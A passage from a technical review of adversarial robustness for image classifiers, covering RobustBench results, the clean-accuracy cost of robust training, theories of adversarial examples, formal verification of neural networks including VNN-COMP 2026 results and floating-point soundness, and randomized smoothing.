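| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 94.78% | 0% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 76.52% | 0% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leading RobustBench model scored 42.66% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of CIFAR-10's ten. The CIFAR-10 record for $\ell_\infty$ was set in 2024 by a model trained with 300 million synthetic images.

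Other papers give different figures for several of these models, usually because they quote AutoAttack alone. For example, some report 62.12% on ImageNet for a MeanSparse model that the leaderboard lists at 58.92%. The RobustBench leaderboard also omits a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images, for which *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

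AutoAttack is slow, taking 5.4 hours on one H100 graphics processor to test a single large model on 1,000 pictures in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method compares where a picture has edges with where the network is sensitive to change, without running an attack. It put pairs of models in the same order as the attacks did about 84% of the time, which is good enough for a first screening, but it gives no accuracy figure. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack across 105 robust models, with a small fraction of the computation.

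### What robustness costs

On ImageNet, the leading robust network has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robustness, because the networks differ in design and size. The robust network is a Swin-L with almost 200 million parameters, and the ordinary one is a ResNet-50 with about 25 million. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models then on RobustBench with ordinary models, including ones of the same architecture where possible. The table shows the average gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

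| Pictures and budget | Robust models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The matched gaps are the better guide to how much clean accuracy is lost through the training method, because the best ordinary ImageNet model in the comparison, CoCa, gets much of its 91.0% accuracy from training on an enormous collection of web pictures. However, for 94 of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same architecture and used a related one. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but only ten of the CIFAR-100 matches are. The ordinary accuracies also come from different papers with different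 training recipes, so a difference of a point or two between rows means little. The loss has shrunk over time, with the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rising from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

Whether robustness justifies the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. The average robust ImageNet model has a clean accuracy of 73.1% and a robust accuracy of 46.7%. An ordinary counterpart would score about 81.6% on clean pictures and, if it resembles the ordinary network on the leaderboard, 0% under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when adversaries have altered more than about 15% of the pictures. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point drops to about one picture in 550.

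Adversarial training can make a classifier worse at handling fog. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest simulated fog. The ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions.

### Why adversarial examples persist

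After more than ten years of work, the best networks still fail on a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures under a change that most people cannot see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that such failures occur because networks are close enough to linear that many tiny changes add up, as in the calculation above. This explains why a single gradient step causes so many errors, but not why training produces weights that respond to patterns no person notices.

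Tsipras and colleagues offered a reason in 2019, with an example in which such weights are useful. Suppose an input has 10,000 faint values, each of which averages +0.02 for a dog and −0.02 for a cat, with a standard deviation of 1. One value is almost worthless as evidence, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time. An adversary who shifts every value by 0.04 towards the wrong animal, a change far smaller than the random variation in each value, reduces that to 2.3%. If the input also has one value that is either +1 or −1 and is right 95% of the time, a classifier that uses only this value scores 95% with or without the attack. Training for clean accuracy alone favours the faint values, and on this account a robust classifier is less accurate on unaltered inputs because it gives up evidence that is real but easily reversed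 by an attack.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested the idea on pictures in the same year. They altered training pictures until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, relabelled each picture with that answer, and trained a new network on the result. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person, for example "cat" on a picture of a dog. The new network still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, so the invisible alterations must have contained patterns that predict the category. This is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that networks use them, but it does not show that they account for every adversarial example.

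A third explanation is geometric, and would apply even to a classifier with a low error rate. Suppose random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ makes a classifier err on 1% of the noisy versions of an ImageNet picture, and the boundary between right and wrong is roughly flat nearby. The nearest error is then only $2.33\sigma$ from the original picture, while the noise typically moves the picture by $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\sigma$. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, errors can be very close to a picture in one direction even though random noise seldom produces them.

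### How many dimensions does a "cat" have?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, took the geometric explanation further by measuring the regions themselves. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that category with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of pure random noise and change it step by step to raise the probability of, say, "cat", stopping once it passes 0.9. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their two measures is the participation ratio,

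$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of a set of perpendicular directions (the principal axes of the samples). If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The other measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, and for the networks it gives only a lower bound.

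The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. The nearest-neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. CLIP, the model from the previous section that matches pictures with captions, exceeded 135,000, and its ratio was about the same for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Nearly all of the sampled images look like static to a person.

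High-dimensional class regions are linked to adversarial examples because a set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid with random position and orientation in the 3,072-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 when the set has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. By the same measure, two random images are 512 apart. If the "cat" region extends in nearly all of these dimensions, a photograph of a truck is probably close to it.

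Salvatore and colleagues predicted that networks with higher robust accuracy would have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and that manifolds of lower dimension would be farther from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to about 74%. The participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, still about 25 times that of photographs, and the squared distance rose from near zero to about 600. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the categories with the lowest dimension, between 80 and 140, yielded samples that a person can recognise as a horse, a dog and a deer.

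This pattern does not establish that high dimension causes the fragility, because adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise the robustness separately. The study did not test for causation directly by training networks to have low-dimensional manifolds and then attacking them. The threshold of 0.9 also affects the networks differently. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about CIFAR-10 test pictures, but robust ones are only 60% to 70% confident, so a robust network's manifold contains only images that it classifies with unusually high confidence. The human side of the comparison includes only photographs that somebody took, although people would also accept many cat pictures that nobody has taken, including noisy ones.

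### Robust classifiers and human judgement

If robust training aligned a network's categories with people's, the network and people should also agree about unfamiliar images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two confidently put in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures, and 60 people chose between the two categories, with ten judgements per picture.

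The classifiers matched an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants matched that individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures meant something to people. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even for pictures that all ten people put in the same category.

Each picture sets two of the four classifiers against each other, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other, and average agreement across the four had to be 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier matched people much better than the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that shared people's categories would have scored about 86%, and none of the four came close. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed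 with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, higher robust accuracy did not go with closer agreement. Adversarial training only constrains a network within a few pixel steps of its training pictures, and most of these images lie far outside that range, which makes this result less surprising.

### Would an adversary bother with tiny changes?

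Critics of norm-bounded tests object that real adversaries don't keep their changes within a set pixel limit. They crop, rotate, recolour and compress images, sometimes in combination, or alter the object being photographed, as a later section describes for road signs. Talluri cites a study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the adversary could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness "should not be equated with accuracy under a particular attack protocol."

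The threat applies literally to content filters, where someone who uploads an image controls every pixel value and can alter it without a later viewer noticing. Even there, an adversary has no reason to stop at four steps if no person will look at the image. Carlini and colleagues, cited in the opening section, offer a more general defense of the test, arguing that a system that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to withstand larger ones. This justifies rejecting a classifier that fails the test, but approving one that passes requires evidence that its robustness extends to changes the developer did not train for.

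Some of the resistance a network gains from training against one kind of attack carries over to other kinds. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) changed the architecture and training scheme of networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The networks' resistance to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, which were not used in training, improved even more than their resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The billion-parameter model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* beat the previous best by about 14 points on $\ell_2$ and 13 on $\ell_1$, also without training on either. But $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are still limits on the total change in pixel values, and turning a detailed photograph by a few degrees exceeds all three limits.

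## What can be proved about a trained network?

For some networks, a program called a verifier can prove whether any attack within the threat model could succeed. It can do this because a trained network is a fixed formula made up of multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear functions.

### Queries and answers

A verification query combines a network $f$ with a specification, the pair of input condition $\Phi$ and output condition $\Psi$ from the opening section. The verifier has to decide whether a counterexample exists:

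$$\exists x:\ \Phi(x)\ \text{ and not }\ \Psi(f(x))$$

A property holds if no input in the given set violates it. When the set is a small region around a test picture, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) simplifies the query by adding a last layer that subtracts each rival label's score from the correct label's score. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so the verifier then has to show that nine differences stay positive throughout the region.

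A verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" for a false property, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Neither quality is much use alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and a program that runs an attack and returns "holds" whenever the attack fails settles every query but gets some wrong.

### One small network, three methods

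Most of the networks that researchers verify use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

$$y = 2.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad -1\leq x_1,x_2\leq 1$$

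The output $y$ could be the lead of the correct label over a rival. The task is to prove that it is always positive.

Interval arithmetic computes the lowest and highest possible values of each operation in the network from the bounds on that operation's inputs. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at least $2.5-2-2=-1.5$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both ReLUs to equal 2 at once, which would require $x_2$ to be both 1 and −1. Interval arithmetic does not account for the link between two quantities that depend on the same inputs, which Szász and colleagues call the dependency problem.

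Linear relaxation keeps part of that link. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\leq\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

With $l=-2$ and $u=2$, the line is $z/2+1$. Putting it in place of both ReLUs gives

$$y\;\geq\;2.5-\Big(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1\Big)-\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\Big)=0.5-x_1\;\geq\;-0.5$$

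The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which raises the bound by 1. The bound is still negative because the line overestimates the ReLU. For example, at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, each ReLU equals 1 but the line gives 1.5.

Splitting removes this error by treating each combination of signs of the two ReLU inputs as a separate case. Within each case, each ReLU outputs either $z$ or 0, so $y$ is a linear expression.

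| $x_1+x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ | Output $y$ | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive or zero | positive or zero | $2.5-2x_1$ | 0.5 |
| positive or zero | negative | $2.5-x_1-x_2$ | at least 0.5 |
| negative | positive or zero | $2.5-x_1+x_2$ | at least 0.5 |
| negative | negative | $2.5$ | 2.5 |

The output is therefore at least 0.5 for every permitted input, and the property holds. No better bound is possible, since $y$ equals 0.5 at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$.

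### Why exact verification can take so long

Two ReLUs give four cases, and $n$ ReLUs can give up to $2^n$, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for a network with 300. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete when the input and output conditions are linear, so probably no method can avoid this growth on every query.

The proof has two halves. Checking a proposed solution is easy: once somebody states which ReLUs are active, finding a counterexample with that pattern is a linear program, and computers solve those efficiently. The other half shows that a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ is 1 if this clause is false and 0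 if it is true. A network with one such ReLU per clause can compute

$$y_1=1-\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\text{sum of the clause's three terms})$$

which reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs another output to rule these out:

$$y_2=\sum_i\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big]$$

Each term is zero at $x_i=0$ and $x_i=1$ and positive in between. An input with $y_1\geq1$ and $y_2\leq0$ therefore satisfies the formula, and a verifier that searches for such an input is solving 3-SAT.

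Unless P equals NP, every complete verifier needs more than polynomial time on some queries, but many practical queries are much easier than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the tools settled all 100 cases.

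### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier first computes a quick bound on the network's output over the whole input set. If that bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier splits a ReLU into its two cases, bounds the output in each, and splits again where necessary.

In the small example, suppose the verifier splits on the sign of $x_1+x_2$. If the sum is negative, its ReLU is zero, and interval bounds on the other ReLU already give $y\geq2.5-2=0.5$, so that case needs no further work. If the sum is positive, linear relaxation of the other ReLU still gives a lower bound of only −0.5, so the verifier has to split again. The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, a successful bound near the start can save the verifier from checking billions of cases.

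Many ReLUs need no splitting because the bounds show that their inputs are always positive or always negative over the region. These ReLUs, called stable, are already linear there. A larger region usually leaves fewer stable ReLUs, which is one reason queries become harder as $\epsilon$ grows. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. For one competition benchmark, Li and Nguyen rewrote networks so that stable ReLUs became unstable without changing what the networks compute, and the properties became harder to prove.

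The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, applies linear relaxation from the output back to the input. At each layer it replaces the ReLUs with straight lines, until it has a linear expression in the inputs whose lowest value is easy to find. The "α" in its name is the slope of the lines that bound the ReLUs from below. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays below the graph of the ReLU, so the verifier can adjust each slope by gradient ascent to make the lower bound on the output as high as possible.

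The "β" is a multiplier used for the splits. In the case where $z\geq0$, subtracting $\beta z$ with $\beta\geq0$ cannot raise the output $y$. Any lower bound on $y-\beta z$ is therefore also a lower bound on $y$, and the verifier sets $\beta$ to make this bound as high as possible. These calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the query to a general optimisation program.

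### Training networks that verifiers can handle

Adversarial training, described in the previous section, reduces the loss on the altered pictures that an attack finds. Because the attack may miss the worst alteration, this loss can be lower than the worst-case loss. Certified training also uses interval bounds on the network's outputs to calculate a loss that no permitted alteration can exceed:

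$$L_{\text{attack}}\;\leq\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(f(x'),y)\;\leq\;L_{\text{interval}}$$

Reducing the interval loss pushes the network towards weights for which even crude bounds are fairly tight, so a verifier needs to do less splitting. It also lowers clean accuracy, because the crude bounds penalise many networks that are robust. A method called MTL-IBP therefore minimises a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss, $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda L_{\text{interval}}$.

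Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six convolutional networks for the 2026 competition. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test queries per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the verifier proved that the network gives the correct label throughout the region.

| Pictures and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
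|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. A timeout counts against certified accuracy even if the network is robust on that image, so timeouts can affect the ranking. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if all its unresolved queries were proved robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network. These results therefore don't show which of the two is more robust.

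A developer who insists on a proof at 8/255 has to accept much lower accuracy on clean pictures. The best certified network in the table scores 57.19% on them, compared with 93.68% for the leading RobustBench network at this budget. Their robustness figures, 35.49% certified and 73.71% under attack, are not directly comparable, since the first is a lower bound and the second an upper bound.

### The 2026 competition

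Researchers have compared verifiers in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, with no bonus for speed, and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more than about 94% of the time.

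The organisers group related instances into benchmarks, each normally with a total time limit of six hours. They rescale the points to give the best tool on each benchmark 100, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The regular track contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, which together had 467 networks and 3,373 instances. An extended track contained another six benchmarks, with 245 instances.

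| Tool | Score (regular track) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN won both the regular and extended tracks, with vibecheck second in both. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 93.8%, and vibecheck settled 3,108 without a penalty. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Their verifier combines mostly known techniques, including interval-style bounds, adjustable slopes, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. A conventional verifier that Bak first published years earlier, nnenum, came eleventh.

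SuperSimple is a minimal tool that its developer entered as a baseline. It runs an attack and then tries linear relaxation, with no splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the difference may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but the pattern suggests that splitting matters much more for proving properties than for refuting them.

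*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, settling 2,575 instances in 16 regular benchmarks. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. The set of benchmarks has grown since then, so the higher count in 2026 does not measure how much the tools improved.

The winner's 93.8% also depends on which instances the benchmarks include. Almost a third of the regular instances come from a single benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, and the winner settled all of them. Without that benchmark, its share is 90.9%. Some benchmark designers also removed the easiest instances or chose budgets that make a property neither obviously true nor obviously false. The table shows the winner's results on selected benchmarks.

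| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
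| ImageNet (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved all 18 of VGG-16's properties, some of which let only one pixel change. The transformers are harder partly because they contain more kinds of nonlinear function than ReLU networks do. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most or all of their weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 traffic-sign queries.

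The 60 instances on Kaulen's certified networks were also hard to settle, because he chose many of them for being slow. The winner settled 38 and vibecheck settled 33.

### Collision avoidance: a property of the task itself

Most of these image queries test only whether a label stays the same, while the ACAS Xu benchmark tests whether a network gives safe advice. Its 45 networks, with 300 ReLUs each, advise an aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five inputs that describe the distance between two aircraft, their directions and their speeds. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

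Because every input has a physical meaning, engineers can define dangerous situations directly as ranges of numbers. One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 is that the advisory must not be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated ranges, including encounters that nobody has flown or simulated. It requires no labelled test examples, and the regions it covers can be far larger than a few pixel steps around a photograph.

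The first attempts to verify these networks took between seconds and days per query, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the fastest tools settled many of them in about two seconds. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, each a specific encounter that an engineer can examine. On a new benchmark that tests whether the networks' outputs respond monotonically to their inputs, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

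Other benchmarks also test requirements of the task. One tests whether a network's predictions for a power grid violate the limits on generators and transmission lines by more than a permitted amount. Another tests networks that serve as certificates for control systems, meant to guarantee that a system stays within safe limits. Its 12 queries cover every state within stated bounds, with two to six variables per state. The property being tested holds in six queries and fails in the other six.

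A proved ACAS Xu property concerns one piece of advice at one moment. It does not establish that following the network's advice over time will keep two aircraft apart. Proving that requires analyzing the network together with the motion of both aircraft, which some verifiers can do for simpler systems. The proof of an ACAS Xu property also takes the network's inputs as given, so it does not protect against a wrong distance reading from a sensor.

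### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, and its developer traced its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its reported counterexamples. SobolBox gave only two, but its method is unsound by design because it can answer "holds" after a search that found no violation.

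Finding a verifier's mistakes requires queries with known answers. The 3-SAT networks provide some, because their creator knew in advance which formulas have a solution. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there.

Nobody knows the correct answer to most queries in advance. If tools disagree, the organisers require the one that answered "violated" to produce a counterexample. A tool that wrongly answers "holds" therefore earns full points if no other tool finds the violation. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received no penalties there but ten on other benchmarks. Its answers may all be correct, but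 the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

### Proofs about real numbers, computers that round

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates $1000+1$ as 1000, so $(1000+1)-1000$ gives 0, while $(1000-1000)+1$ gives 1. Real processors keep many more digits, but they add long lists of numbers in an order that can change with the hardware, the software and the batch size.

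Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier that is sound for the ideal network can be unsound for the deployed one. They also built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but switch to wrong answers under a particular precision or order of additions. Every verifier they tested missed at least one of these networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had earlier reported inputs on which rounding errors contradicted the results of two verifiers.

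These networks are malicious constructions. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so a proof that a score stays above 0.5 is much safer than a proof that it stays just above zero. But a buyer who does not trust a network's supplier cannot assume the network is ordinary. Szász and colleagues expect that a remedy will need strong assumptions about the machine that runs the network. If the machine always performs the same additions in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and account for the rounding.

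Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, rather than the formula. This would cover rounding and other details of the implementation, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), general tools for verifying software do not scale well to large networks.

Rounding also makes counterexamples ambiguous. Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In earlier competitions the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a tiny margin, so in principle both "holds" and "violated" could count as correct for one query. In 2026 they required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If the network's output violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample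 kept its points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise tools that had answered "holds".

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier has thousands of lines of code optimised for speed, and a bug in any of them could make its result wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is harder, but one remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check step by step.

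In the small example, the written proof would list the three cases from branch and bound, with a line of arithmetic for each. When both ReLUs are active, $y+2x_1=2.5$. A counterexample would need $y\leq0$, and $x_1$ is at most 1, so the left side could not exceed 2. This is a contradiction, so this case contains no counterexample. By Farkas' lemma, whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like this one. The verifier has to find the weights, but the checker only has to multiply and add to confirm the result.

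Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built PICID, a verifier that writes such proofs in a standard format. An independent program then checks the proofs using exact arithmetic, and more than 99% passed. PICID gave a wrong result on one query, and its proof showed which steps might have caused the error. The guarantee still has gaps because PICID handles only ReLU networks, its proofs omit the preliminary simplification of the query, and nobody has formally verified the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes a checker for an older verifier, Marabou, and uses a programming language that lets users prove the checker sound.

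Proof length is another obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made proofs about ten times smaller on several benchmarks by removing steps the final argument does not use.

A more ambitious approach is to carry out the whole verification in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from its basic rules. *TorchLean* (2026) does this in the proof assistant Lean for interval bounds, which it proves sound. It also implements basic forms of linear relaxation, but its implementation of the full α,β-CROWN search is unfinished. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters can crash a proof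 assistant.

VNN-COMP does not yet demand proofs for the answer "holds". Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

### Small networks and small regions

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The smallest of the open vision-language models discussed earlier has 4 billion parameters, more than 50,000 times as many. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found that scaling to large models and the lack of validation under real conditions are persistent problems. For most large models, developers have to settle for weaker guarantees, such as the statistical ones in the next section.

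The regions these proofs cover are also small. The transformers' proofs allow each pixel value to change by one step out of 255. The MetaRoom benchmark comes closer to a physical change because it covers movements of an indoor robot's camera. The winner settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 queries and proved 93 of the properties. However, the camera may move only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotate a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is much less than a camera shakes on a moving robot.

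Researchers can also describe larger changes by attaching an image generator to the classifier and verifying the two as one network. One benchmark does this for slanted handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 of its queries. The proofs cover every slanted digit that the generator can produce within the stated limits. Testing is needed to determine whether real handwriting stays within what the generator can produce.

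Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, write that researchers usually verify a model and not the system around it. Even if a traffic-sign classifier is proved to give the same label throughout a region of inputs, the camera software may crop the picture in the wrong place before the classifier receives it, or the braking program may fail to use a correct label.

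## What guarantees remain when exact proof is out of reach?

When a network is too large for a verifier, its developer can still get a statistical guarantee by running it many times on randomly altered inputs. The guarantee can fail, but only with a small probability that the developer chooses in advance. In randomized smoothing, the best-known method, the guarantee covers a modified version of the classifier instead of the original.

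### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

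Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates them for each picture in four steps.

1. Add random noise to the picture about 100 times, classify the noisy copies, and take the majority label as the candidate.
2. Classify $n$ fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the true probability of that label. The bound may be wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. If it is not above one half, abstain.
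4. Convert the bound to a radius, $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$.

The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every picture within $\ell_2$ distance $R$. When an adversary moves the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The worst case for the candidate label is a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, with the candidate label only on the near side. That boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$ away, and the label keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches it. This argument doesn't depend on the network's design or size.

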